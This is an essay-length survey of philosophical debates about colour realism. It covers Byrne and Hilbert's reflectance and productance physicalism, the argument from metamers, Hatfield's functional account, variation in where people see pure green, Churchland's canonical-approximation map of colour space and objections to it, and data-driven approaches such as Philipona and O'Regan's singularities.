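Byrne and Hilbert (2003) identify a colour with a *type* of reflectance, which we can think of as a set of profiles. P and Q belong to the same set, so they are the same colour. An exact shade of yellow is a narrow set, and yellow in general is a much wider set that contains it. One shirt can therefore have several colours at once, just as a scarlet coat is also red.

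Membership of these sets depends on the light. If the light in the first band doubles, the short cones' average rises to (2 × 0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25 for P but to (2 × 0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35 for Q, so P and Q no longer match. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* describes this as one case of a more general effect, in which a change of light can also make surfaces match that used to look different. A definition of the types therefore has to name a light. *Imprecise color constancy versus color realism* (2003), a commentary on Byrne and Hilbert's paper, suggests using a surface's standard colour coordinates under one agreed light, though it also questions whether human vision can determine a surface's type accurately enough. Naming a light doesn't make membership subjective, but physics doesn't determine which light to name, just as it doesn't determine which eye to use.

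### Why purple looks more like blue than like green

Colours resemble one another in ways that their reflectance profiles don't obviously explain. Byrne and Hilbert explain these resemblances by four *hue magnitudes*: red, green, yellow and blue. As Jakab sets out the definitions, a surface has some red magnitude if, under light with equal energy at every wavelength, it stimulates the long-wavelength cones (L) more than the middle-wavelength cones (M). It has some blue magnitude if it stimulates the short-wavelength cones (S) more than the other two together. The reverse inequalities give green and yellow respectively. Colour experience represents the proportions in which a surface has these magnitudes.

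Suppose that we measure each magnitude by the size of the difference, and take three surfaces with made-up cone responses:

| Surface | L | M | S | L − M | S − (L + M) | Proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 30 | 20 | 60 | 10 (red) | 10 (blue) | half red, half blue |
| Blue | 25 | 25 | 70 | 0 | 20 (blue) | all blue |
| Green | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 (green) | 0 | all green |

Purple shares a magnitude with blue but not with green. The resemblance between purple and blue is then a fact about the surfaces, and experience represents it accurately.

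This looks like Newman's trick, since it defines a relation among surfaces by copying the visual system's comparisons. But the definition is a short rule that applies to surfaces nobody has seen, and it can fail, as a simple version does. The philosopher Michael Tye proposed that a surface looks neither yellowish nor bluish when it reflects as much light in the S range as in the L and M ranges together. Jakab points out that most white and grey surfaces reflect more in the L and M ranges, so by this rule they should look yellowish. Tye and a co-author replied that the formula could be corrected without harm to the theory. Philosophers still dispute whether any such formula yields the similarities that people see, and some, including C. L. Hardin and Mohan Matthen, think the mismatch is substantial.

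### Lamps and filters

Traffic lights and stained glass also look coloured, but not because of their reflectance. Without an amendment, the theory would imply that people are mistaken whenever they see a red brake light as red. Byrne and Hilbert therefore replace reflectance with *productance*, a surface's disposition to reflect, transmit or emit light in a certain proportion to the incoming light. In *Color realism redux* (2003), they defend this view, "productance physicalism", against their commentators.

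A shirt's productance is the same as its reflectance, but a lamp's productance varies with the light that reaches it. Suppose that a sign reflects 0.2 of the long-band light that reaches it and also emits 0.3 units of its own. When one unit reaches the sign, it sends out 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 units, a proportion of 0.5. When a tenth of a unit reaches it, it sends out 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.32 units, a proportion of 3.2. The proportion is undefined in complete darkness, so the definition again has to specify a light.

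With the amendment, the theory no longer implies that many colour experiences are false, but red becomes a more mixed class that includes tomatoes, stained glass and brake lights. Jakab and Brian McLaughlin have questioned whether reflecting, transmitting and emitting light have a common core.

### The argument from metamers

Metamers are the basis of a well-known argument against identifying colours with physical properties:

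1. Some surfaces with different reflectance profiles look exactly the same colour to normal viewers in good light.
2. Surfaces that look exactly the same colour in these conditions are the same colour.
3. So a colour is not an individual profile. If it is physical, it must be some other physical property that these surfaces share.
4. The surfaces share no physical property except their effect on viewers like us.
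5. So colours are not physical properties of surfaces.

If colours are individual reflectance profiles, then P and Q are different colours even though they look the same. Hatfield finds this position in Hilbert's book. It has some support, because two surfaces that match in one light often look different in another. But it implies that no human being has ever seen exactly what colour anything is.

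Byrne and Hilbert accept that P and Q are the same colour, but deny that they share nothing physical. Both surfaces have the averages 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Like the parcels that fit through a letterbox, they form an objective class, even if only creatures like us have any interest in it. (Paul Churchland, whose account comes next, looks for a physical feature that would unify the class better.)

An opponent could instead say that metamers share no independently motivated physical property, which is probably true, but Byrne and Hilbert already concede this. To reach the original conclusion, the opponent would have to show that a surface can have only properties that interest physicists, which seems false.

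Like Byrne and Hilbert, Hatfield takes colours to be groups of reflectances that may have little in common physically, but he concludes that colour is a relational property. He compares it to being a nutrient, which depends both on a substance's chemistry and on which animal eats it. If a mutation shifted everyone's cones, Hatfield could say that surfaces had changed colour for human beings, whereas Byrne and Hilbert would say that the surfaces had kept their colours and that people now saw different ones. On both views, though, an experience of a shade is accurate if the surface belongs to the right class, and that class can contain very different reflectance profiles.

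### What colour vision is for

A milder complaint is that colour vision is a poor instrument because it loses information, as metamers show. Hatfield replies that whether it is poor depends on its function. The vision scientist Horace Barlow held that the function of colour vision is to distinguish different distributions of energy over the spectrum. By that standard, every pair of metamers is a failure. Barlow calculated how well eyes with various sets of receptors would separate artificial spectra whose energy rises and falls in regular waves. He found that a fourth type of cone would add little, because each human cone responds to such a broad range of wavelengths. Hatfield calls this analysis rigorous, but objects that Barlow never argued that separating spectra would help an animal survive.

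In Hatfield's view, colour vision serves to tell apart the kinds of surface that an animal meets and that matter to it. Suppose an eye evolved to pick out green plants against soil and rock. If two kinds of rock look the same, the animal loses nothing, and it may even benefit from seeing fewer irrelevant differences. A pigment that would look exactly like the leaves does no harm if it exists nowhere in the animal's surroundings. Such an eye merges things whose differences don't matter to the animal, as the bird did with the two kinds of sweet berry.

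The biological evidence that Hatfield cites fits this picture better than it fits Barlow's. One review of animal colour vision reports that vertebrates discriminate well by lightness alone, and that adding colour improves their performance by as much as a third. A study of tropical fish concluded that their two types of cone evolved to increase the contrast between objects and sea water, which lets through a very narrow range of wavelengths at depth. Dark objects stand out best to a cone tuned to the colour of the water, and light objects to a cone tuned away from it, so neither type needed to help recover a spectrum.

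Hatfield also argues that seeing red need not mean seeing ripe fruit, even if finding fruit was the only reason the ability evolved. Early vision supplies a feature of the surface, which the animal uses together with shape and texture to recognise fruit. On this view, the content of colour experience is about surfaces, whereas a theory like Millikan's might have made it about food.

But Hatfield shows only that metamers need not involve a loss of relevant information. Human colour classes may still group together surfaces that differ in relevant ways, and one of his own examples gives reason to suspect that they do. The biologist Timothy Goldsmith attributed the spectral positions of the middle- and long-wavelength cones mainly to the accidents of mammalian ancestry, since mutations seem able to shift these pigments only within a range of about 35 nanometres. If Goldsmith is right, the borders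 between human colours are partly accidental and unlikely to match the useful distinctions exactly.

### How often metamers occur

The measurements by Foster and colleagues bear directly on Hatfield's reply. Of their 50 scenes, 29 showed mostly vegetation and 21 mostly rock, buildings and painted surfaces. Their largest change of daylight was from the bluish light of the polar sky to yellowish light like that of a low sun, and they allowed for the eye's adaptation to each. They set the threshold for a match at roughly the smallest visible difference, then counted how many matching pairs came to differ by at least one, two, three or four times that threshold. Typical results, converted from the logarithms that they report, were:

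| | Vegetation | Rock and buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that match in bluish light | 2.6 in 10,000 | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| Share of these that then differ by at least 1 threshold | 65% | 52% |
| at least 2 thresholds | 26% | 13% |
| at least 3 thresholds | 10% | 4% |
| at least 4 thresholds | 4% | 1.5% |

Multiplying the first row by each of the other rows gives the overall frequency of metamers. For vegetation, this falls from about 17 in 100,000 pairs at one threshold to 1.1 in 100,000 at four thresholds.

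The low overall frequency supports Hatfield, because metamerism will rarely prevent an animal from distinguishing two surfaces when it has to. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* adds further support, with simulations showing that metamerism is even rarer in real surroundings, where light from different directions has different spectra. But rarity doesn't weaken the argument against identifying colours with physical properties, which needs only one pair of surfaces that look the same and have different profiles. Foster and colleagues recorded no two identical profiles in any scene, so every match they counted was such a pair, although the differences may often have been tiny.

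Matching pairs often stop matching when the daylight changes, which counts against the idea that a colour class is in practice just one material or one profile seen repeatedly. If colour experience represented two matching surfaces as having the same profile, it would often be wrong by enough for a change of daylight to reveal the difference. Byrne and Hilbert avoid this error by identifying colours with sets of profiles. The frequency of these mismatches also limits Hatfield's reply, because an animal that needs to know whether two matching leaves are of the same kind can't safely rely on colour alone. Even so, many of the mismatches are slight. Among matching pairs in scenes of vegetation, the median difference after the change of daylight was only about one and a half times the threshold.

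The higher figures that Foster reported in 2025 combine metamerism with the effect of moving sun and shadow, which redistribute the light over a scene. To separate the two, Foster also simulated a change in the daylight's spectrum alone for 18 scenes. In the simulation, 26 per cent of matching pairs came to differ by at least one threshold and 0.016 per cent by at least four. With real changes over 1 to 15 minutes, the shares were 63 and 6 per cent. The largest mismatches therefore come mostly from uneven lighting, which would make even two pieces of the same cloth differ in colour. The simulated share at four thresholds is also far below the 2006 figures for the same pair of daylights, so estimates of strong metamerism depend heavily on the scenes and the measure of colour difference.

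### Disagreement about pure green

The classes defined so far depend on the human eye, but people's eyes differ. Pure green is green with no trace of blue or yellow, and Jakab notes that people with normal colour vision place it at different points in the spectrum, from about 490 to 520 nanometres. They also choose different coloured chips as pure green. Suppose Ann sees pure green at 500 nanometres and Ben at 515. Light at 508 nanometres looks slightly yellowish to Ann and slightly bluish to Ben. A surface that reflects this light to them can't be both if its hue is independent of the viewer, so at least one of them is wrong. The definition of hue magnitudes doesn't help, because it refers to cone responses and people's cones differ too.

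Byrne and Hilbert accept that some surfaces are pure green and that we may never know which. They argue that denying this assumes we can check every fact. They imagine a population of intelligent thermometers that measure temperature in only one way, differ slightly from one another and have no theory of what their readings represent. There would still be an exact temperature, even if none of them could determine it.

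Jakab concedes that the position is consistent, but finds no evidence for it. Temperature has effects, such as melting and expansion, that don't vary from one observer to another, and these justify identifying it with the average energy of moving molecules. Hue has no comparable effects. The thermometer comparison shows that there could be an unknowable fact about pure green, but gives no reason to think there is one. For Ann to be correct and Ben wrong, something would also have to make 500 nanometres the right setting. The theories of content in the previous section don't identify what that would be, because each viewer's state varies reliably with its own part of the spectrum, and nobody has shown that evolution favoured one setting over the other. We therefore can't find out who is right, and it's also unclear what being right would consist in.

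Jakab thinks variation in how people see colours differs from variation in how they see shapes, which nobody takes to show that shape is subjective. An experience of shape has parts. Seeing a plate as oval means representing one axis as longer than the other, and a ruler can show that this is false. An experience of pure green has no such parts to compare with the surface. The visual system could set its neutral point between red and green where the ratio of a surface's reflectance in the L and M ranges is 1 to 1, 1.2 to 1 or 2 to 1, and Jakab sees no mistake in any of these settings.

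Jakab does accept that comparisons between colours can be wrong, as when an orange patch looks to someone more like a blue-green patch than like another orange one. This concession matters because Ann and Ben would agree on most such comparisons. They place 508 nanometres between the same neighbouring hues and disagree only about where pure green falls in the sequence. Colour experience could therefore be accurate about the order of hues even if no single surface is pure green for everyone.

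Pure hues may yet have a physical standard. Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan examined a correlation between the hues people call pure and certain "singularities" in how light signals from surfaces change with the illumination. They found that the correlation holds for a wide range of lights and sensors, so it is not a peculiarity of human cones. But the singularities would settle the dispute only if they picked out the same green as pure for every viewer. If they fell in different places for different eyes, they would explain why Ann and Ben disagree without showing who is right.

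Other replies try to reduce or remove the disagreement:

| Reply | What Ann and Ben's experiences are about | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowable fact (Byrne and Hilbert, Tye) | One pure green for everyone | Nothing seems to determine which green it is |
| Small errors (Keith Allen) | The same hues, which both see more or less accurately | There must still be a correct hue for them to miss |
| Relativism (McLaughlin) | Pure green for Ann, pure green for Ben | They don't disagree, and a surface has no hue except relative to a viewer |
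| Broad categories only | Green, which both see correctly | The finer differences in experience are not about viewer-independent hues |

Allen argues that the differences between people are smaller than they look, and that we can't generalise from pure green to other colours because it is unusually variable. This makes the errors smaller but leaves open what they are errors about. Relativists need no hidden standard and can still treat colours as physical, since they take pure green for Ann to be a type of reflectance that her eyes pick out. But on their view, colour is much more private than most people suppose.

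The reply that only broad categories are shared fits best with the idea of accuracy at low resolution. Ann and Ben both see the light at 508 nanometres as green, and both are right. Jakab objects that studies have found people differ over the borders of broad categories too, and that it is hard to see how a broad colour could be a type of reflectance independently of observers if a narrow shade isn't one.

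The finding about borders limits the reply but doesn't defeat it. Suppose Ann calls everything from 488 to 560 nanometres green and Ben everything from 496 to 568. They agree on 64 of the 80 nanometres that either of them calls green. The argument from narrow shades to broad ones is weaker still. Even if two people can't both be right about a narrow shade, they can both be right about a broad one, just as two clocks a minute apart can both correctly show that it is afternoon. A problem remains, because neither Ann's eyes nor Ben's pick out the overlap. We find it by comparing the two ranges, and it shrinks as we add more people.

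The reply also risks making the content coarser every time someone finds a disagreement, which would protect colour experience from error in the same way as widening a class to include every mistake. It needs a reason to stop at a particular resolution, and Shea provides one by asking how much an animal's success depends on fine accuracy. If Ann and Ben are equally good at finding fruit among leaves, the difference between green and red explains a good deal of their success, but the exact position of pure green explains none of it. By that test, their experiences represent broad colours, and we have no reason to credit them with a viewer-independent content about pure green that one of them must be getting wrong.

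## Churchland's account of colour experience as a low-resolution map

Byrne and Hilbert concede that physicists have no use for the classes of surfaces that look alike in colour to people. Paul Churchland thinks this concedes too much. In *On the Reality (and Diversity) of Objective Colors* (2007), he describes a feature of reflectance profiles that he thinks unites each class, and he defines it without reference to vision. If he is right, colour classes are objective, there is a reason to group surfaces this way that doesn't depend on human vision, and human colour experience is a fairly accurate map of these classes.

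### Maps in the brain

The paper relies on a general theory of how brains represent things, which Churchland calls *domain-portrayal semantics* and restates in the last chapter of *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), the collection that reprints the paper. A population of brain cells has an activation space, just as a layer of a neural network does. Experience strengthens the connections that repeatedly carry signals to a cell at the same time, and this gradually shapes the space into a lasting arrangement of landmarks, such as the typical patterns of activity for different voices. The arrangement represents a range of features if the distances between its points mirror the similarities among those features.

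On Churchland's account, the correspondence between the colour map and what it represents is structural, and it holds or fails for the map as a whole. Perception works like the "you are here" arrow on a street plan. When someone looks at a white mug, the senses activate one point on a colour map that was already in place.

Churchland treats correspondence itself as the essence of representation, whereas Shea counts a correspondence as content only if the animal uses it. This makes Churchland more vulnerable to Newman's objection. To avoid the objection, he has to specify the similarities among surfaces in physical terms, without copying them from the similarities among experiences.

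For the inner half of the colour map, Churchland relies on a model by the vision scientists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson, in which the cones feed three kinds of cell: green/red, blue/yellow and white/black. Each kind has an activity level from 0 to 100, and 50 is neutral. For a vivid red, the green/red cells are at 100 and the others at 50. The combinations of activity levels that ordinary surfaces can produce form a roughly spindle-shaped solid. Black is at the bottom, white is at the top, and the greys run up the axis between them. The hues circle the axis, and more saturated, or vivid, colours lie further from it.

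The model makes some surprising predictions. For example, staring at a yellow patch tires the blue/yellow cells, so a black patch viewed immediately afterwards should look blue but still as dark as black, a combination no surface colour can have. Churchland prints patches for readers to try, but cautions that such trials do not replace proper experiments.

It is harder to say what the spindle is a map of. Reflectance profiles seem to have no order of their own, and C. L. Hardin and others have argued that colours are therefore not real features of objects. Churchland replies that the order becomes visible when we draw the profiles differently.

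### From a profile to a wave

A reflectance profile is usually a wiggly line on a flat graph, with wavelength running from 400 to 700 nanometres and reflectance from 0 to 1. Churchland rolls the graph into a cylinder, so that its right edge meets its left edge. A wavelength λ then becomes an angle around the cylinder:

θ = 360° × (λ − 400) / 300

He next cuts the cylinder with a flat plane. The cut is an ellipse, or a circle if the plane is level. To find its height at each angle, take the cylinder's radius as 1, so that a point on its wall lies at (cos θ, sin θ). A plane has the height H + p cos θ + q sin θ, where p and q are its slopes in the two horizontal directions. This is the same as

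height = H + T cos(θ − φ)

with T = √(p² + q²). When we unroll the cylinder again, the ellipse becomes a smooth wave that rises and falls once between 400 and 700 nanometres. H is its average height, T measures how far the plane tilts, and φ gives the position of the peak.

Churchland chooses the plane for each profile by two rules. First, the area between the wave and the parts of the profile above it must equal the area between the wave and the parts below it, which makes H the profile's average reflectance. Second, the tilt and peak position must make these equal areas as small as possible. The resulting wave is the profile's *canonical approximation*. For example, a wave with H = 0.5, T = 0.25 and a peak at 580 nanometres has a reflectance of 0.75 at 580 nanometres and 0.25 at 430, the opposite point on the cylinder.

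Churchland says that, as a matter of geometry, every profile has exactly one canonical approximation. This is true of profiles without sudden jumps, but not of all profiles. Suppose a surface reflects 0.9 from 400 to 475 and from 550 to 625 nanometres, and 0.1 everywhere else. Every wave with an average height of 0.5 and a tilt of up to 0.4 fits it equally well, wherever the peak is, because any reduction in area on one side of the cylinder is matched by an equal increase on the opposite side. Real surfaces seldom have such sharp jumps, and minimising the squared gaps instead of the areas would give every profile a single approximation.

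The three numbers seem to correspond to the three ways in which colours vary:

| Canonical approximation | Colour experience |
|---|---|
| Height, H | Brightness, from black to white |
| Tilt, T | Saturation, from grey to vivid |
| Peak position, φ | Hue |

The set of possible waves also matches the spindle in shape. Since a wave can't go below 0 or above 1, its tilt T can't exceed its height H or 1 − H. At a height of 0.5 the tilt can reach 0.5, but at 0.9 it can reach only 0.1. The set therefore narrows to a point at the top and bottom, as the spindle does, and the hues circle both in the same order. Churchland calls this match "the answer to a color realist's prayer".

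Churchland adds that the solid of waves bulges slightly, like the real colour solid and unlike the double cone in textbooks. This resemblance isn't evidence for his account, because the bulge depends on how we plot the waves. The sides are straight if we plot T itself as the distance from the axis, but if we plot the angle of tilt, they bulge by an amount that depends on how wide we draw the cylinder.

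### Colours are the whole profiles

Churchland identifies a surface's colour with its full reflectance profile, including every wiggle. He does not identify it with the profile's canonical approximation, which is a perfect wave, because almost no surface reflects light that way and so almost nothing would be coloured. He thinks the wave captures the finest differences between profiles that people can see.

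Two metameric shirts therefore have different colours, both of them yellow. Byrne and Hilbert count the shirts' shade as a single colour, while Churchland's view is close to the view Hatfield found in Hilbert's early book. To make his view seem less odd, Churchland compares colour vision with hearing. The sound of an oboe is a mixture of frequencies, and many slightly different mixtures sound identical to us. We conclude that our ears miss some differences between sounds, not that sounds are unreal.

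The hidden differences are easy to reveal. Churchland imagines moving two yellow buttons side by side through a rainbow cast on a wall by a prism. The buttons match at every point if their profiles are the same; otherwise, one becomes lighter than the other somewhere in the rainbow, which even a colour-blind viewer can see. General knowledge also helps. Two ripe cherries that look alike probably have the same surface chemistry and so the same profile, whereas a plum and a patch of purple paint probably don't.

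Churchland also keeps reflected, transmitted and emitted light separate, whereas Byrne and Hilbert combine them into a single property, productance. He counts six families of colour: those of surfaces, lamps, stained glass, the blue sky, oil films and prisms. A stove element can have two colours at once, charcoal grey by reflection and dull red by emission. On his account, people see all six families with a visual system that evolved mainly for seeing surfaces.

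Churchland's claim that colours are full profiles makes experience accurate but coarse, and it could be true even if the wave is the wrong description of what we see. But colour classes have a physical unity that doesn't come from the eye only if his claim about the wave is also true.

### How close the match is

Churchland admits that the map is distorted. People notice smaller changes in wavelength between green and red than elsewhere, because the sensitivities of two of the cone types overlap there. The eye responds so weakly near 400 and 700 nanometres that a surface reflecting mainly at those wavelengths looks darker and greyer than would be expected from its wave. Vivid yellow also looks brighter than other vivid colours, although all of them lie at the same height in the solid of waves. He replies that distortion does not stop something from being a map, since Mercator's map of the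 world is far more distorted.

The distortion of brightness is larger than this suggests. The Standard Observer's brightness weighting is about 250 times as great at 550 nanometres as at 420, whereas H weights every wavelength equally. A surface that reflects all the light from 400 to 500 nanometres and none outside that range has an average height of one third, as does one that reflects only the light from 500 to 600, and all of it. Under light with equal energy at every wavelength, the first is about 7 per cent as bright as a perfect white surface and the second about 76 per cent.

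Some of Churchland's hue labels are also inaccurate. He defines a maximally saturated red as any reflectance profile whose approximation has a height of 0.5, the greatest possible tilt and a peak at 630 nanometres. The simplest example is a surface whose profile matches that approximation exactly. According to the Standard Observer's data, this surface is light orange, because it also reflects about two thirds of the light at 570 nanometres. Moving the peak to about 645 nanometres produces a pale red. The mistake is easy to correct because the order of the hues stays the same.

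The agreement in shape and dimensions is weak evidence, because too many reasonable orderings of surfaces fit the spindle. Instead of using the cylinder, we could divide the spectrum into three equal bands and record a surface's average reflectance in each. Every surface would then have a place in a cube. If we stand the cube on its black corner, white is at the top, greys run up the middle, and red, yellow, green, blue and purple circle the axis in the right order. The cube also narrows to a point at both ends. Yet the bands and the wave sort surfaces into different classes, so a match in shape and dimensions can't show which classes people see. The problem resembles Newman's, although the relations here come from simple rules.

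Churchland tested his account directly by checking whether metamers share a canonical approximation. He used two pairs, one from Hardin and the other from a book on colour management by Bruce Fraser and others. He traced each profile onto a transparent sheet and rolled it into a cylinder. He then slid a second cylinder, marked with ellipses of various tilts, inside the first and turned it until he found the closest fit, measuring the areas by adding up narrow strips.

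| Profile | Peak (nm) | Height | Tilt (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardin, two humps | 520 | 14% | 17% |
| Hardin, one hump | 535 | 13% | 16% |
| Fraser, taller | 530 | 33% | 33% |
| Fraser, other | 530 | 29% | 35% |

In both cases the two approximations are close, and Churchland considers the differences at or near the limit of what people can distinguish. The second difference is easier to see than he suggests. On the standard lightness scale, which runs from 0 to 100, flat greys that reflect 33 and 29 per cent of the light score about 64 and 61, and most people could see that difference if the two were side by side.

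Two pairs of surfaces could not establish the claim even if they matched perfectly. All four surfaces are green, and Churchland gives no estimate of the error in measuring by hand. He also doesn't compare these pairs with dull greens that look different, whose waves might be equally similar. Most importantly, he only tested whether surfaces that look the same share a wave. He didn't look for surfaces that share a wave but look different.

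### Pure and mixed hues

In *Philosophy and Color*, Hardin raises a different objection, based on the physiologist Ewald Hering's distinction between pure and mixed hues. Some reds contain no trace of any other colour, while every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. There are four pure hues (red, yellow, green and blue) and countless mixtures. But it makes no sense to call a reflectance profile pure or mixed, so Hardin concludes that identifying colours with profiles leaves out something central to colour.

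The objection also applies to the solid of waves. All positions of the peak around the cylinder are equivalent, so nothing marks a peak that looks yellow as special or one that looks orange as a blend.

Churchland accepts this for the sake of argument, but thinks Hardin has the requirement backwards. A map has to reflect the structure of what it maps, but it may also have other features. For example, a street plan is light and crumples easily, although the city is neither light nor easy to crumple. He suggests that the contrast between pure and mixed hues is a by-product of the wiring that compares green with red and blue with yellow. His best example is temperature. The skin has one kind of receptor for warmth and another for cold, and the two sensations differ in kind. Temperature itself has no such division at the level of the skin, but nobody denies for that reason that we can learn about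 it from sensations of warmth and cold.

Hardin infers that colours are unreal because some features of colour experience have no physical counterpart. Churchland's map comparison answers this, but it needs some way of telling which features of a map are incidental. Users of a street plan ignore its weight, whereas people notice that orange is reddish and use such comparisons when they mix paint or describe a colour, so this feature is harder to dismiss as incidental. Temperature is also an easier case than colour, since physicists had an account of it that didn't depend on the skin. Churchland's equivalent for colour is the wave he calls the canonical approximation, so his reply is only as good as that wave. Byrne and Hilbert take on more of the task of finding physical counterparts by looking for magnitudes in surfaces that match the four pure hues.

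### Surfaces that should look grey

The colour scientist Rolf Kuehni and Hardin examined the untested direction in *Churchland's Metamers* (2010). They argue that Churchland's method misplaces a significant number of reflectance profiles in the colour solid, and they give two sets of counterexamples to his claim about metamers. Churchland appears not to have published a reply.

A further example is simple enough to check by hand, and the check is this report's own. Consider a surface with the profile

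R(θ) = 0.5 + 0.4 cos 2θ

A surface's reflectance can rise and fall twice around the cylinder. Suppose it is 0.9 at 400, 550 and 700 nanometres, and 0.1 at 475 and 625. Since 400 and 700 meet at the join, the curve has two humps on opposite sides of the cylinder. Tilting the plane to fit one hump better makes it fit the other worse, so the best plane is level, at a height of 0.5. Churchland's rule therefore puts this surface in the same class as a plain grey that reflects half the light at every wavelength. But one hump is at 550 nanometres, where the eye is close to its most sensitive, and the other is at the ends of the spectrum, where the eye sees very little.

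The Standard Observer has three sets of weights, X, Y and Z. X gives most weight to long wavelengths, Y to middle ones and Z to short ones. Y also measures brightness. The table gives the three weighted sums as shares of those for a perfect white surface, calculated in 10-nanometre steps for light with equal energy at every wavelength. A neutral grey has the same share in all three. The third surface has the same two waves turned upside down, with humps at 475 and 625 nanometres.

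| Profile | X | Y | Z | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | grey |
| 0.5 + 0.4 cos 2θ | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.36 | green |
| 0.5 − 0.4 cos 2θ | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.64 | purple |

The green, the purple and the grey all have the same canonical approximation. On a standard scale of colour difference (CIELAB), the green and the purple are each about 46 units more colourful than the grey, and the smallest difference people can see is roughly one or two units.

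Churchland allows that, as an exception, surfaces reflecting a lot of light near the join may share a wave and yet look slightly different. This exception might cover the green surface, which reflects 0.9 there, but not the purple one, because that surface reflects only 0.1 at the join, has both of its humps well inside the visible range, and looks more than slightly different from grey.

The comparison with a Mercator map doesn't help here either. A Mercator map shows Greenland as far too big, but it shows it in only one place. If the colour solid were a map of canonical approximations, it would show a single place at three widely separated points.

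Two-humped profiles occur in ordinary objects such as leaves, which reflect more light around 550 nanometres than on either side and whose reflectance climbs steeply as the wavelength nears 700. The crude three-band rule does better than the wave on this test. For the surface with a hump at 550, it gives averages of about 0.42, 0.67 and 0.42, and so correctly classifies the surface as green.

The wave and the eye group profiles in the same way only if the changes to a profile that leave the wave unchanged are the same changes that leave the cone responses unchanged. They are not, because the wave gives all wavelengths equal weight, while the cones are more sensitive to some than to others.

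Churchland could repair his rule by weighting each wavelength according to the eye's sensitivity. With suitable weights, the classes would match those of human vision exactly. But the definition would then depend on the eye again, and the result would be much the same as the triplets of averages described earlier. Colour experience could still represent profiles accurately at low resolution, but Churchland would lose the independent physical feature that was supposed to explain why these profiles, and no others, belong together.

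Lighting raises a related difficulty. The canonical approximation depends only on the surface, so it is the same in every light, whereas two surfaces can match in sunlight and differ under a lamp. They either share an approximation or they don't, and whichever it is, Churchland's rule gives the wrong answer in one of the two lights. (Isaac's further criticism, that the colours around a surface also affect how it looks, belongs to the next section.)

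### Wavelength or frequency

Wayne Wright argues in *The Physical Unnaturalness of Churchland's Ellipses* that even if the waves had sorted surfaces just as people do, the classes would still lack physical significance, because they depend on a convention of measurement. He grants that Churchland's method is objective and matches human colour space strikingly well, but objects that an equally appropriate way of measuring light sorts the same surfaces into different classes.

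Physicists can describe light by its wavelength or by its frequency, which is proportional to 1/λ. The choice makes no difference to how much light a surface reflects at a given point in the spectrum, but it does change how much of the spectrum each stretch takes up. Take one surface that reflects all the light from 400 to 550 nanometres and none from 550 to 700, and another that does the opposite. On the wavelength scale each covers half the range, so both have an average height of 0.50. On the frequency scale, the first surface's share is

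(1/400 − 1/550) / (1/400 − 1/700) = 7/11 ≈ 0.64

and the second's is 4/11, or about 0.36. In Churchland's terms, they are equally bright on one scale, but on the other the first is nearly twice as bright as the second. The surfaces are the same in both cases.

Changing the scale also changes which surfaces belong to the same class. When we plot reflectance against wavelength, the green surface from the last example has the same level plane as plain grey, so the two belong to one class. When we plot reflectance against frequency, the short-wavelength part of the profile stretches and the long-wavelength part shrinks. The humps then no longer balance, so the best plane for the green surface tilts while the one for grey stays level, which puts the two surfaces in different classes.

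Churchland's reply to the argument from metamers depends on a physical feature that unites each class. Wright's argument removes that feature, since physics provides no reason to prefer one scale to the other. Churchland could choose wavelength, much as Byrne and Hilbert have to choose a light, but he claimed that a physicist would have reason to pick out his types. Byrne and Hilbert never claimed this for theirs, and he criticised them for conceding the point.

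The choice of range has the same weakness. People see light from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but there is no physical reason to stop there. Including some ultraviolet, which bees see, would change both the average and the fit. There is also no physical reason to join the two ends. Churchland introduces the cylinder by observing that both ends of the spectrum appear to tend towards purple, which is a fact about human experience. He is right that one can calculate a canonical approximation without mentioning eyes, but someone who knew nothing about eyes would have had no reason to roll the graph into a cylinder.

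### Structure in measured surfaces

Churchland fixed the form of his wave in advance. One could instead measure many surfaces and look for structure in their profiles. If a few curves accounted for most of the variation, they would describe something about the surfaces themselves, and the eye might turn out to track it.

A. Kimball Romney and Tarow Indow tried this in *Munsell Reflectance Spectra Represented in Three-Dimensional Euclidean Space* (2003), using 370 chips from the Munsell system, a standard collection of painted samples arranged by hue, lightness and vividness. They looked for the curves whose weighted sums best reproduce all the chips' reflectance profiles. With three curves, each chip gets three coordinates, and so a position in ordinary space. The resulting arrangement resembles Munsell's, although the calculation used only the chips' reflectances.

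This improves on the cylinder because the data determine the curves. It may also explain why Churchland's wave works as well as it does, since smooth profiles have few bends for a single wave to miss. But the chips are a peculiar sample, because the makers of the Munsell system chose them so that neighbouring chips would look equally different to people. Part of what the analysis recovered may therefore be the makers' choices, which depended on human vision. Leaves, soils and rocks would be a fairer test.

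Three curves summarise the variation in surface profiles usefully but not completely. If every profile were a weighted sum of the same three curves, the three cone responses would normally be enough to work out the weights, and therefore the whole profile. Two surfaces with different profiles could then never match exactly. Foster and colleagues found metamers in natural scenes, which shows that real surfaces vary in more ways than three curves can capture. The variation they leave out helps make metamers possible.

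David Philipona and Kevin O'Regan took a different route in 2006, which Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, describe and criticise. Philipona and O'Regan asked how a surface changes the information in light that is available to the three cone types. For each surface they calculated a 3 × 3 table of numbers, A, that converts the cones' responses to the incoming light into their responses to the reflected light. They then looked for incoming lights that the surface only dims, without changing the proportions of the three responses. If v is the list of responses to such a light, then

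A v = r v

where r is the share that remains. A typical surface has three such lights, each with its own r. If one or two of the shares are close to zero, the surface alters light in an unusually simple way, and Philipona and O'Regan call it *singular*. They found that the most singular chips lie close to the best examples of red, yellow, green and blue.

The result may supply the physical counterpart to the pure hues that Churchland's reply to Hardin lacked, and it does not depend on how the brain compares cone signals. Philipona and O'Regan supported it with data from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages picked the best example of each of their basic colour words from a chart of coloured chips. The four coloured chips picked most often were at or near the four peaks of singularity.

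Johnson and Wright doubt that the mathematics means what it seems to. Each surface has its own table, and so its own three special lights. The shares for a red chip and a blue chip therefore measure different things and can't be compared directly, even when both are near zero. The special lights may also have no physical meaning outside the calculation that produced them. A baker could define a fixed mixture of flour, butter, sugar and eggs as one ingredient, but that wouldn't make the cake simple. For 12 per cent of the tables, some of the shares were not real numbers.

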